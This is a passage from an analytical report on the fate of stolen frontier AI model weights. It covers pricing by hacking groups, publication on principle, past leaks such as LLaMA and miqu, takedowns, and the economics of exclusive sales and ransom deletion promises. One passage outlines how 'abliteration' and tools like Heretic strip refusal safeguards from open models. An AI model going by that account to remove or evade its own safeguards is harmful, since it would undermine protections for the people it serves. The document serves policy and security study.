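Code is also harder to use than weights, which produce useful work as soon as the buyer has them running on suitable machines. A buyer of code has to study it, and a legitimate software company would be foolish to copy it. For hackers, much of the code's value may lie in the passwords and keys it contains, and GitHub changed its most important ones soon after it discovered the theft.

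In 2022 Lapsus$ reportedly asked $1 million for a tool to bypass the mining limit on Nvidia's graphics cards, ten times the highest price in the table. Because the tool would have worked immediately, its price may be a better guide to the price of weights than the price of code is, although it too was only an asking price.

The threat to publish for free also lowers the price. Someone who doesn't mind others having the files can wait for the free release, so the seller can charge a high price only to a buyer who needs exclusivity. A frontier developer might badly need to keep its weights private, because a public release could cost it far more than a leak of GitHub's code would cost GitHub. A ransom demand for weights could therefore be much higher than anything in the table.

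Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more, about a thousand times the last asking price for GitHub's code. But a young hacker can't easily reach such a buyer. The state might suspect a fraud, the hacker might suspect a police trap, and neither could go to court if the other cheated. TeamPCP's self-described spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that he had earned about $20,000 in all from his work with the group. Someone in that position might sell a frontier model for a tiny fraction of its value because he knew no richer buyer. Low prices on a hacking forum may therefore reflect the sellers' limited access to buyers more than the value of what they are selling.

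### Whether a group would fear the response

A government would probably pursue people who published a dangerous frontier model much harder than it pursues people who leak source code. This would give some gangs a strong reason not to publish one. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major American fuel pipeline. DarkSide, the group behind the ransomware, said it wanted money and did not mean to create problems for society. Within about a week it announced that it had lost control of its servers and was closing, and several criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware. Some of DarkSide's members probably continued under another name, but they clearly preferred not to be the American government's main target.

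A gang with a steady income has a lot to lose, so it would probably rather collect a ransom quietly than release the weights publicly. TeamPCP and Lapsus$ are less cautious. In March 2022, two days after Microsoft confirmed it had been breached, British police arrested seven people aged 16 to 21 in their investigation of Lapsus$. A London jury later found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's hacking. The arrests evidently didn't deter everyone, since hackers were using the Lapsus$ name again in 2026.

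In August 2026, Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, and accused them of belonging to TeamPCP. They face 14 charges between them, and neither had been convicted then. In July, the group's spokesperson had told KrebsOnSecurity that if investigators had already identified him, it was out of his control and he would make peace with it. The threat of prison has little effect on someone who already expects to go there. The spokesperson also claimed to have left the group in March, before most of the cases described here.

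Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher who has followed TeamPCP, told KrebsOnSecurity that the group seems to be motivated by a mix of money, disruption, attention and ideology. He thinks such hackers take risks that professional criminals or an intelligence service wouldn't accept. He also thinks AI tools have made it much easier to turn published research into a working attack, so hackers can now operate on a large scale without first learning discipline.

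Criminals capable of stealing a frontier model used to be experienced groups with a business to protect, which gave them a reason not to publish the weights. If AI lets inexperienced hackers carry out difficult thefts, the first criminals to get frontier weights may be people who aren't afraid to publish them.

### Dumping and renting

The forecast depends a lot on which criminals steal the weights. An established reseller of AI access already has customers and a payment system, so it would probably try to rent out the model. An extortion group would more likely threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays, because it knows how to do that and may not know how to run a very large model. It might then publish the weights, or miss its own deadline and keep looking for a buyer, as seems to have happened with GitHub.

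A single group could also do both, because renting out a model doesn't use up the file. It could rent the model out for six months, sell a few copies and then publish it. The best reason not to publish is the rental income, because customers would not keep paying for a model they could download or get from a cheaper reseller. That reason disappears when an equally good model becomes free, when the group loses access to computing power, or when its members expect to be arrested and want to be remembered.

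Keeping the model private during those months might be difficult. CPO Magazine reports that a rival group called PCPJack has already attacked TeamPCP and stolen some of its internal tools. Security experts quoted by KrebsOnSecurity say TeamPCP is more a community of hackers from several gangs than a single organisation. If several members had copies of a frontier model, any one of them could end the group's rental business by publishing it.

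## The view that someone with access would publish them on principle

A gang member might publish a stolen model for fame or out of spite, but other people would do it because they thought it was right. They wouldn't have to be criminals or spies. An engineer who already works with the model could decide that the public should have it too. In the known leaks of AI models, though, the people who later copied the files have explained their principles much more fully than the people who leaked them.

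### The case for publication

People who hold this view think that powerful AI models are too useful and important to belong to a few companies or states. Whoever controls a model decides who may use it, for what and at what price, and can change the terms at any time. That control ends once everyone has the weights, so they see publishing them as a public service.

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, argued for publishing model weights on principle in March 2023. On *llama-dl*, a web page that offered a fast download of a leaked Meta model, Presser wrote as shawwn that individuals should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. In an interview with The Verge, Presser looked forward to every child having an expert personal teacher and expected the gains from spreading AI to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one. Presser also argued that misusing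 a language model takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack.

Hawley (2023) and fellow US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta to complain about the same leak, but they agreed that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses. They also worried that keeping AI expertise in a few companies could entrench those companies.

The argument gets stronger after a theft, because keeping the weights from the public doesn't protect anyone from a thief who already has them. Someone who knew about the theft could reasonably think that the public's defenders should have the model too, especially if they thought dangerous users were few or incompetent.

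### Why one person is enough

A government publishes a stolen model only if its leaders decide to. A person acting on principle needs nobody's agreement. If *n* people can copy the file, and each has a probability *p* of publishing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance is about 5 percent a year with 50 people, about 39 percent with 500, and more than 99 percent with 5,000. Nobody knows the real value of *p*, which must be far lower where copying is difficult and punishment is severe. The formula also assumes that people decide independently. If they mostly agree about the danger, the chance is lower in a normal year but could jump after a scandal that changes many minds at once.

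The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a related problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose everyone with access wants to do good, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether publishing the weights would help. The most optimistic person will publish them if they think it would help, even if everyone else expects a disaster. So the more people have access, the more likely it is that someone will publish by mistake.

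The people with access to the weights include the developer's staff, any customers with their own copies and, after a theft, the thief's engineers, contractors and allies. Governments can screen their people, but Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden both had security clearances, as did the CIA engineer behind the Vault 7 leak of hacking tools.

Banerjee thinks outside activists are very unlikely to publish weights unless AI makes attacking computers much easier than defending them. Far more people, including many with little skill, might then be able to steal weights, and nobody would have screened those people.

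### NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu

NovelAI is a subscription service for generating stories and images. On 6 October 2022, days after its image generator went on sale, an intruder got into code repositories belonging to its developer, Anlatan. The model and much of the company's code soon appeared as a torrent on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

Anlatan responded with legal notices. On 12 November it complained to Google about shared notebooks distributing the leaked files, and Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* records another notice dated 22 November. At the end of the month Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository and 23 copies of it, saying it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before. Judging by its name, the repository held a version for graphics cards with little memory, so somebody had apparently adapted the software for cheaper computers within two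 months of the leak.

Meta announced the LLaMA family of language models in February 2023 and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it had approved. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. CyberScoop reported that someone asked Meta on its GitHub page to add a link to the torrent. Meta's spokesperson defended the policy of sharing models with researchers.

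Presser became involved while waiting for the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours to download. The leaker had left a personal download link from Meta in the files, apparently by accident. Presser announced the link publicly, and Meta disabled it within about two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the weights to a hosting service that charged nothing for downloads.

A user called "Miqu Dev" posted the third model, miqu, on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Three days later Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked version carried a watermark. It was also quantised, meaning that someone had stored its numbers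 less precisely so that it would run on smaller computers.

Mensch suggested in a comment under the file that Mistral might deserve credit, but he did not demand that Hugging Face remove the file. Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2, whose weights were already public, and said it had since made good progress. A developer with an unreleased frontier model would be very unlikely to react so mildly.

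### What the leakers wanted

Nobody has publicly established why any of the three did it. NovelAI's intruder might have wanted attention or a free image generator. Some users thought the company deserved no sympathy because it had trained its model on artists' work. One of them, a bystander to the theft, asked in a Hugging Face discussion, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, whether that training wasn't piracy too.

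The LLaMA leaker has never been publicly identified. Presser thinks the leaker was an approved recipient, not a Meta employee, and that Meta could trace the person through the download link left in the torrent. Leaving the link there looks more like carelessness than a considered political act. For miqu, we have only Mensch's description of the leaker as "over-enthusiastic", which could equally describe someone excited about a good model or a believer in open AI.

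The people who spread the files said more. One user asked Hugging Face to remove miqu, arguing that keeping it would discourage companies from contributing. Others answered in *Ethical issue(s)*, a discussion attached to the model. One called the technology too important to keep "under lock and key". Another thought Llama 2 would not exist without the first LLaMA leak, and others promised to upload miqu again if it disappeared. These replies are good evidence that a leaked model will find willing distributors, but much weaker evidence that people with access will leak one for the same reasons.

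### Leaks of documents, papers and books

Some people who leaked other kinds of restricted data certainly acted on principle. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables, hoping to start a public debate about American wars and foreign policy. She chose which collections to hand over but could not have read every document in them. WikiLeaks and several newspapers first published selected cables, often with names removed. In September 2011 WikiLeaks published all the cables unredacted, after two Guardian journalists had published a book containing the password to an encrypted copy.

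Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists many of the agency's files in 2013 to expose mass surveillance. He claimed to have evaluated every document he disclosed and left the journalists to decide what to print. A committee of the US House of Representatives later disputed that he was a careful whistleblower, saying most of the files he took had nothing to do with privacy. Still, the journalists published only a small part of what they received.

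Sci-Hub and Anna's Archive publish whole collections rather than selecting the works that the public most needs to see, because their operators think the public should have all of them. Alexandra Elbakyan started Sci-Hub in 2011 to give everyone free access to scientific papers, and it has collected tens of millions of them. A US court awarded the publisher Elsevier $15 million against it in 2017, but the site stayed online. The anonymous operators of Anna's Archive, which began in 2022, copy books and papers from other collections and distribute them as torrents, so that the collection can survive if the site goes offline.

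Anyone who publishes weights has to act more like Elbakyan than like Snowden, because there is no simple way to remove the dangerous parts of a model as a newspaper would black out a spy's name. A whistleblower who wants to expose a developer can usually do it with emails or test results, which don't give anyone a dangerous tool. The person most likely to publish weights is therefore probably someone who believes in free access. A whistleblower might still need the weights to prove that a developer had hidden something in the model, but could give them to a few trusted researchers. Each researcher would then be a later holder, and the release of the unredacted cables suggests that such an arrangement may not last long.

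### Copies, takedowns and modified versions

On 20 March 2023, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove Presser's download page. GitHub removed the original repository and people's copies of it, 403 in total. The page (Presser, 2023) survives on at least one independent site, and the original torrent didn't depend on GitHub.

By then people had also made LLaMA easier to use. That month the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran the model on an ordinary laptop, and Simon Willison used it to run the smallest version at home. Stanford researchers trained a variant called Alpaca to follow instructions, but held back its weights while they talked to Meta. In *Runaway LLaMA*, the education company DeepLearning.AI observed that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules. This difference somewhat weakens the claim that publication serves the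 public, at least when the publisher has no right to the file.

An accident at Anthropic in 2026 shows how much faster copying can be when more people are interested. On 31 March the company included a debugging file in a routine update of Claude Code, its programming tool. The file pointed to an archive that contained about 500,000 lines of source code but no model weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic blamed human error and said that no customer data had leaked.

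The blog post *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, by wshoffner, reports that users made more than 41,500 copies of the leaked code on GitHub. GitHub disabled over 8,100 repositories at Anthropic's request, but other copies were on decentralised platforms that don't respond to such requests. The developer Sigrid Jin rewrote the core of the program, which made it less clear what Anthropic could still demand. Fortune (2026) noted that an early version of Claude Code had also exposed its source in February 2025. A takedown request by Anthropic (2025) the following month seems to concern that earlier code and covered only 15 repositories.

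A set of weights is much larger than source code. LLaMA's files totaled 219 gigabytes, and the cost of distributing that much data would normally discourage a volunteer. Presser avoided that cost by using a free service, and torrents spread it among downloaders.

Takedowns do work against people who can be identified and have something to lose. The developers of Heretic, a free program that removes a model's safeguards, withdrew all the modified versions of Meta's Llama they had published after Meta sent them a legal notice, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. But the Heretic Project has also put copies of the program on a German site and a decentralised network, in case GitHub removes it. Users can also organise to keep banned models available. When the image-model site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, its users moved more than 5,000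 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Removing safeguards from AI models has become a popular hobby. Hugging Face hosted about 600 "abliterated" models in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). The method relies on a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request, and someone with the weights can edit that part out.

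Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that by July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. In October the site took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. Another version, which the same creator said refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests, was still on the site in November.

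Most of these models probably come from weights that developers published deliberately, and many are variants of the same few originals. The total is therefore weak evidence about leaks, or about how many people use the models for harm. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who created Heretic, says most of the demand is for legitimate research. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Either way, the numbers leave little doubt that strangers would quickly produce unrestricted versions of a published frontier model.

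### Whether they would publish a dangerous model

The three leaked models had modest capabilities. NovelAI's generated images, and LLaMA was about as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had been selling for more than two years. Only NovelAI's leak is known to have begun with a break-in. Mistral said it had distributed miqu "quite openly", and we can't assume that a developer would share its most dangerous model as freely as Meta and Mistral shared theirs.

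A leaker who thought a model could help someone start a pandemic would need a very different justification, and Presser accepted this. Asked to imagine random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in a basement, Presser answered, "No, but we're not there yet," and thought AI might become dangerous within the next ten years. This suggests that at least some supporters of open AI models would refuse to publish one that frightened them.

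Less reassuringly, each of them would decide for themselves when that point had come. Presser recalled that people had also called the largest version of GPT-2 dangerous in 2019, and that four years later nobody cared about it. Someone who has heard several such warnings and seen no disaster may dismiss the next one, even if it is correct. The developer's own staff would have better evidence because they can see the test results. This is perhaps the best reason to expect restraint from them, but all of them would have to be convinced.

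After the first leak, declining to share the weights matters much less. Presser wrote that personal opinions about LLaMA's safety were mostly irrelevant because determined hackers could already get the torrent. Anyone sharing a dangerous model could use the same reasoning, including many people who would never have leaked it themselves.

### Whether free models remove the motive

Good open-weight models reduce what the public gains from a leak. They now trail the best closed models by months, so an engineer who leaked a model already on sale might go to prison for giving the public a model about as good as one it could soon have downloaded legally.

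The earlier leaks fit this explanation fairly well. LLaMA was better than the models the public could freely download at the time, and miqu beat the other open models in most tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Free models have improved greatly since then, and no leak of a language model has attracted as much attention. But developers have also tightened their security, and a leaked model no better than the free ones would probably attract little notice.

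Free models do least to remove the motive to publish weights when a developer keeps a much stronger model to itself or shares it only with chosen partners. People who oppose concentrated control of AI object most to this situation, and there is no free substitute. Governments could create the same problem by restricting open-weight releases. The Heretic Project gives "authoritarian attitudes towards AI" as its reason for spreading copies of its program, so tighter rules might persuade some people with access to a secret model that publishing it is more important.

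## Whether a stolen file can be sold to one buyer only

Selling a stolen model for a high price is harder than uploading it for everyone, because the customers who would pay most usually want to be the only ones with the file. The thief can promise to delete its copy after the sale, as TeamPCP did when it offered GitHub's code, but the buyer can't check. Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, and their arguments suggest that a thief would get only a small part of what a stolen model is worth to an exclusive holder.

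### Judging a file before paying for it

Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox for inventions in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962).

The paradox applies only partly to weights, because the thief can run the model and let the buyer send it questions. The buyer then learns what the model can do without receiving the file. If the developer already sells access to the model, a swindler could fake this demonstration by forwarding the questions to the developer's service, so it is more convincing for an unreleased model. Arrow suggested that a buyer who can't judge an item might go by the average value of similar information in the past. Nobody has such an average for stolen frontier models, and the nearest comparisons have low asking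 prices. TeamPCP wanted only $25,000 for Mistral's code.

Arrow also saw that, without legal protection, "any one purchaser can destroy" the seller's monopoly, because copying the information costs little or nothing. The owner could keep the information and use it himself, but he may be worse at exploiting it than other people. A hacker with a stolen frontier model but no data centre has this problem.

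### Competing with your own next sale

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *Durability and Monopoly* (1972) that a seller who owned the whole supply of something that never wears out would get only the competitive price, not a high monopoly price. The competitive price is roughly the cost of supplying one more unit.

The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) sets out the reasoning. Once a seller has sold to the customers who will pay the most, he can earn more by selling to others for less. The first customers expect this and wait for the lower price. If he can cut his price quickly, they hardly have to wait, so he has to start low. One more copy of a file costs almost nothing, so by this reasoning the price would be near zero. *Durable Goods Monopoly with Free Disposal* (2025) applies the same idea to consumer data, where a broker selling a dataset competes with her own later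 offers.

Coase's argument fits stolen weights only by analogy. His customers didn't care who else owned the product, but a spy agency that has bought a model may care a lot. A second sale would then reduce the value of the agency's copy as well as lower the price for later buyers. Models also go out of date, so a customer who waits for a lower price gets a more dated model. This helps the thief keep the price up for customers who mainly want the model soon, but it doesn't help customers who want to be the only buyer.

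### Sellers who deliver nothing

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* shows how dishonest sellers can ruin a market for honest ones. Suppose the quality of a product, *q*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a seller will accept any price above *q*. If buyers knew *q*, they would pay up to 1.5*q*, and every product could be sold. But they don't know it, and at a price *p* only sellers with *q* below *p* will offer their product, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers will therefore pay at most 0.75*p*, which is less than the price whatever the price is, so nothing is sold.

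*Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, a 2009 paper by the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio, used this model to explain why stolen credit card numbers were so cheap. On the open chat channels where thieves advertised, a card might cost between 50 cents and $12 even if its owner had thousands of dollars available. Many sellers on these channels were "rippers", who took the money and sent nothing. In one study of a channel, 22 percent of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check, so they weren't real card numbers.

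Cheating acts like a tax on every deal. In Herley and Florêncio's example, a fraudster pays $3.50 for each stolen card number, and a working one is worth $35 to him. He can still double his money if 80 percent of the numbers come from rippers, sellers who cheat their buyers. This figure follows from the assumed prices, and nobody has measured the true share. None of the studies they drew on had observed a completed sale.

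They also noticed that a buyer of stolen account details needs exclusive access, because several thieves can't each empty the same account, but nothing stops the seller from selling the details many times. For buyers of stolen weights, repeated sales are probably a bigger problem than fakes. A buyer will discover a fake model as soon as he runs it, but he can own a real one for a year without learning that five other people bought it too.

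### What a doubtful promise is worth

Suppose a buyer values a stolen model at *V* if nobody else gets it from the thief and at *W* if others do. (The developer has the original in either case.) If the buyer expects the thief to resell with probability *r*, the most it should pay is

> (1 − r)V + rW

If *V* is $10 million, *W* is $0.5 million and *r* is 0.9, the file has a 10% chance of being worth $10 million to the buyer and a 90% chance of being worth $0.5 million. The ceiling is therefore $1 million plus $450,000, or $1.45 million.

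| Chance of resale (r) | Most the buyer should pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million |
| 0.5 | $5.25 million |
| 0.9 | $1.45 million |
| 0.99 | $595,000 |
| 1 | $500,000 |

Each extra percentage point of doubt costs the thief $95,000. As *r* approaches 1, the most a buyer will pay falls to *W*, the price of a file that anybody can buy. A thief who intends to delete the file loses as much as one who is lying about it, because the price depends on what the buyer believes. The price falls further if the seller might take the money and deliver nothing. If the buyer thinks half of such sellers are these "rippers", the $1.45 million becomes $725,000.

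At *r* = 0.9, three ordinary sales at $500,000 each bring in slightly more than one exclusive sale, so a thief whom nobody trusts gains little by promising exclusivity. A thief who has promised it can make another $500,000 by selling to a second buyer anyway. Buyers can work this out too, which is a reason for *r* to be high.

How much the risk of resale matters depends on what the buyer wants the model for. A government that mainly wants translation and office work might value the model at $10 million if no other buyer had it and $9 million if others did. It would still pay up to $9.1 million if the chance of resale were 90% (*r* = 0.9). The risk lowers the price substantially only when other holders would make the model much less useful to the buyer, as in a search for unknown software flaws. The buyer also needs exclusivity only while the model is better than freely available ones, so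 a resale two years later may not matter to it.

### When victims paid for deletion

Companies that pay a ransom for stolen data are buying something close to exclusivity, since they pay the thieves not to let anyone else have the file. Several of these deals have become public, and the thieves often broke them.

LockBit was a criminal group that supplied ransomware to freelance hackers in return for a share of the ransoms. It told victims in its ransom notes that they could trust it because nobody would pay in future if it failed to delete their data (Martin, *LockBit held victims’ data even after receiving ransom payments to delete it*). After British police got into LockBit's systems, the National Crime Agency announced in February 2024 that some of the data there belonged to victims who had paid (*International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*). By May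 the agency had concluded that LockBit "did not routinely delete stolen data" after payment (*LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, 2024).

LockBit's argument fails only because its victims couldn't see what it did with their data. Keeping the data therefore did its reputation no harm until the police intervened, and at least 2,110 victims negotiated with it to some degree. LockBit also made other claims that nobody could check. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, it apologised and said it had thrown him out, but he stayed, built 127 more attacks and collected several ransoms. However, the agency hasn't said that LockBit resold the data it kept.

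In February 2024, hackers working with a group called BlackCat stole data from Change Healthcare, which processes about 15 billion American medical claims a year, and disrupted its systems. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom. On 3 March, an affiliate calling himself Notchy complained on a criminal forum that BlackCat had kept all of the money, and wrote that "their data [is] still with us", Krebs on Security (2024) reported. BlackCat shut down two days later.

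About a month after the payment, a different group, RansomHub, threatened to publish the same four terabytes unless Change Healthcare paid again. According to SecurityWeek's *Second Ransomware Group Extorting Change Healthcare* (2024), RansomHub said that former BlackCat affiliates were joining it, which would explain where it got the data. The article adds that the quick first payment had probably encouraged the second demand. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that he couldn't rule out that the hackers had made copies, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*. Lawmakers said at the hearing that some patients' records had already appeared online, CBS News reported.

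UnitedHealth had paid BlackCat's leaders, but an affiliate held the file. The leaders might have meant to keep their promise, but they couldn't make an affiliate they had just cheated keep it too. Someone buying weights from a gang would run the same risk with every member who had a copy.

PowerSchool, an American company that sells software to schools, paid a ransom after a breach in December 2024. It asked for proof that the data had been destroyed, and the hacker sent a video of the data being deleted. In May 2025 somebody used data from the same breach to demand money from the Toronto school board, The Record reported in *Toronto school district says data not deleted after ransom was paid* (2025). Its source said that four boards had received such demands. In a letter to customers that week, Gulati (2025), the company's chief executive, wrote that this had always been a risk "despite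 assurances and evidence". North Carolina's education department said the assurance that the data had been destroyed "has proven to be incorrect", Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported.

A video of somebody deleting a file doesn't prove that no other copy exists. Matthew Lane, a 20-year-old student, received four years in prison in October 2025 for hacking and extorting two companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (2025). SC Media names PowerSchool as one of the companies and puts the ransom at nearly $2.9 million. Lane seems to have kept little of it, since he forfeited only about $161,000. It isn't publicly known whether he sent the later demands or somebody else had a copy.

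We can't estimate from these cases how often thieves break such promises, because when a gang takes the money and deletes the data, journalists have nothing to report. The LockBit finding is less affected by this problem because the police examined the group's own servers and didn't rely on victims to come forward. Criminal sellers probably keep a copy more often than not, but it is much harder to guess how often they go on to use it.

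### An exclusive sale of source code

The closest public precedent for selling a valuable stolen file to one buyer is the 2021 theft from CD Projekt Red, the Polish company behind the games Cyberpunk 2077 and The Witcher 3. The company refused to negotiate. Tom's Hardware's *Hacked Witcher 3, Cyberpunk 2077 Source Code Allegedly Sold* (2021) reported that the hackers apparently leaked the code of a smaller game, Gwent, and put the rest up for auction. Bidding started at $1 million, and a bid of $7 million would have ended the auction at once.

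The sellers soon withdrew the data from auction. MCV's *CD Projekt Red’s stolen data has reportedly been sold* quotes a forum post in which they said they had accepted an outside offer on condition of "further non-distribution". Nobody disclosed the buyer or the price. The only evidence of a sale was the sellers' word, and they had an obvious reason to invent one if nobody had bid.

By June the code was circulating. Video Games Chronicle's *Stolen CD Projekt data including Cyberpunk’s source code has reportedly leaked* connected the files with the February theft, and Screen Rant attributed the release to a new group of leakers. According to Gamepressure's *The Biggest Leaks in Gaming History*, a password protected the main files at first, and the group asked $10,000 for it, calling the request a "charity fundraiser".

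If there was a buyer, exclusivity lasted about four months at most. The hackers may have broken their promise, the buyer may have resold the code, or someone else may already have had a copy. If there was no buyer, the case suggests that even a famous file with a large audience may not sell on exclusive terms. The asking price fell from at least $1 million for sole possession to $10,000 for a share, a wider gap than the one between *V* and *W* in the example above. But buyers may not have paid these prices, and some of the drop may reflect four months of aging in a new game's code rather than the loss of exclusivity.

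### How sellers of software flaws manage it

The secretive market for unknown software flaws seems to support exclusive sales of information. Researchers who find such a flaw in a phone or a browser can sell it, usually as a working attack, to governments and the companies that supply them. In 2019 the broker Zerodium publicly offered up to $2.5 million for exclusive rights to an attack that could break into Android phones without any action by the owner.

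Sellers of software flaws face the same obstacles as a thief selling model weights. Charlie Miller, a former National Security Agency employee, wrote in 2007 about selling a flaw to a US government agency for $50,000. He had struggled to determine a fair price and to prove what he had without revealing it. Another flaw became worthless when Microsoft fixed it before he could complete the sale.

The market has developed ways around this, such as paying in stages. When the journalist Andy Greenberg published a list of typical prices in Forbes in 2012, he explained that they assumed an exclusive sale and that buyers sometimes paid in instalments, which stopped if the software's maker fixed the flaw. This discourages the seller from selling the same flaw twice, because the more hackers use it, the more likely the maker is to notice and fix it, which would end his payments.

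Brokers also help, because they know both sides, often test the attack before money changes hands, and would lose their business if they were caught cheating. Greenberg described one in Bangkok who took a 15 percent commission. Many sellers expect to sell another flaw next year, so a good reputation is worth money to them. A Russian researcher supplied several flaws to Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying software to governments. He accepted payment in instalments and quoted three times his normal price for exclusivity, according to company emails leaked in 2015.

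So sellers can charge for exclusivity even when nobody can see what they keep, but they don't necessarily honour it. The buyer of a software flaw, like the buyer of stolen weights, usually can't detect a discreet second sale. An employee may also steal and resell the tools of a company that keeps its promises, as a manager at the exploit maker Trenchant did when selling its tools to a Russian broker. Most sellers of flaws also work openly enough to sign contracts, which a fugitive selling stolen weights can't do.

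### Which of these methods would work for weights

Paying the seller in instalments would discourage resale less for weights than for software flaws, because a model works just as well after a second sale. If the seller published the weights, the buyer would notice and could stop paying, but the buyer might never find out about a quiet sale to another government.

Suppose the buyer in the earlier example pays its $1.45 million in twelve equal monthly instalments and will stop if it catches the thief reselling. Suppose also that a second sale would bring in $500,000. After eight payments, the thief is still owed about $483,000, so from then on it gains by reselling even if the buyer is certain to find out. If the buyer has only a 30% chance of discovering a resale, the thief gains by reselling from the start.

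A more trusting buyer would give the thief more to lose. If *r* is 0.3, the ceiling is $7.15 million, and twelve instalments of that size would deter a resale until the tenth payment, even with the same low chance of discovery. The same two parties could therefore settle on a high price that mostly deters resale or a low one that doesn't, depending on what they expected of each other. Given the record of LockBit and BlackCat, a buyer seems more likely to distrust a criminal seller.

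Instalments also let the buyer cheat by stopping payment once it has the file. The thief's only remedy is to threaten to publish the weights or sell them to someone else, which might work because this buyer has paid extra for exclusive access.

A trusted broker could hold the money while the buyer tests the model, which would deal with rippers and with most of Arrow's paradox. But the broker can't search the thief's drives for other copies, and he may keep one himself if he handles the file. Contracts enforced by a computer program have a similar weakness. *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2023) proves that a seller can avoid Coase's result with contracts that it may either keep or replace in each period. That seller is trying not to cut its price, though, and a program can check a price but not how many copies of a file exist.

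Repeat business would depend on whether the thief could steal again. A group with lasting access to a developer could sell each new model to the same customer, and would lose that income if it were caught selling copies to anyone else. A hacker who got in once, through a hole that has since been closed, has no future sales to lose.

### What a state can buy besides a promise

A government, unlike a criminal buyer, can protect a thief from arrest, give him somewhere to live and pay him a salary. Because a salary has no set last payment, he would still have income to lose if he sold the file again. If he lived in the buyer's capital, watched by its security service, looking for another customer would also be hard and dangerous.

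The government may want the thief to stay silent, because a boast about the sale would expose the theft. It may also want his help, since he knows how he got in and what else was on the developer's computers, and he may be able to get the next model. A state that might pay a few million dollars for a file it expected others to have too could reasonably pay much more for the file, the thief's silence and two years of his work.

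This only controls the people the state has hired. If four accomplices elsewhere have copies, and each is 20 percent likely to resell, the chance that at least one does is 59 percent. The ceiling in the example then drops from $10 million to about $4.4 million, even if the hired man is loyal. The thief also has reason to hesitate, because a government that can protect him can also take the file and lock him up.

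### How different sellers would adapt

A criminal who can't reach such a government, or doesn't dare to, has to make money without exclusivity. He could sell many cheap copies, which would spread the weights more widely than any other option, but he would have to sell quickly because each buyer could resell the weights for less.

The thief could also demand money from the developer. If the developer expected a public release to cost it $100 million, and thought the thief 90 percent likely to release the model even if paid, it could in theory still justify paying him up to $10 million not to. That is far more than any buyer in the example would pay at the same level of distrust, so extortion may be more profitable than a sale even for a thief who is widely distrusted. But the developer would have to consider that paying once might invite a second demand, as seems to have happened to Change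 Healthcare.

The thief can avoid this problem by renting out access to the model. Coase suggested leasing as a solution for a monopolist of a durable good, and EconPort (2006), an economics teaching site, notes that under reasonable assumptions such a monopolist earns more by renting than by selling. Renters never receive the file, and most don't mind that others use the model too, so the thief needs only a supply of chips to run it on.

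A state selling to another state can promise exclusivity more credibly than any of these criminals. The two governments know each other's identity, expect to deal with each other for decades, and trade in other things, so a buyer that finds out it was cheated can cancel an arms order or close a base. If that lowered *r* to 0.2, the ceiling in the example would be $8.1 million. A government has much more to lose by cheating than a hacker who wants to retire, though the resale would still be hard to detect and governments can fall out with their partners.

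The buyer may not need full exclusivity. Often it only wants to keep the model from a particular enemy, and a seller's promise to do that is easy to believe if the seller has the same enemy. Pakistan could probably trust China not to sell a stolen model to India. It would have less reason to trust Russia, which has sold India weapons for decades.

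## Whether aligned governments and contractors pass on hacking tools and stolen data

Governments with a common enemy don't necessarily give each other valuable files, even though a common enemy may make a seller's promise believable. Hacking tools and stolen databases are better evidence on this than nuclear technology because they are files, like weights, and a recipient can often use them the same day.

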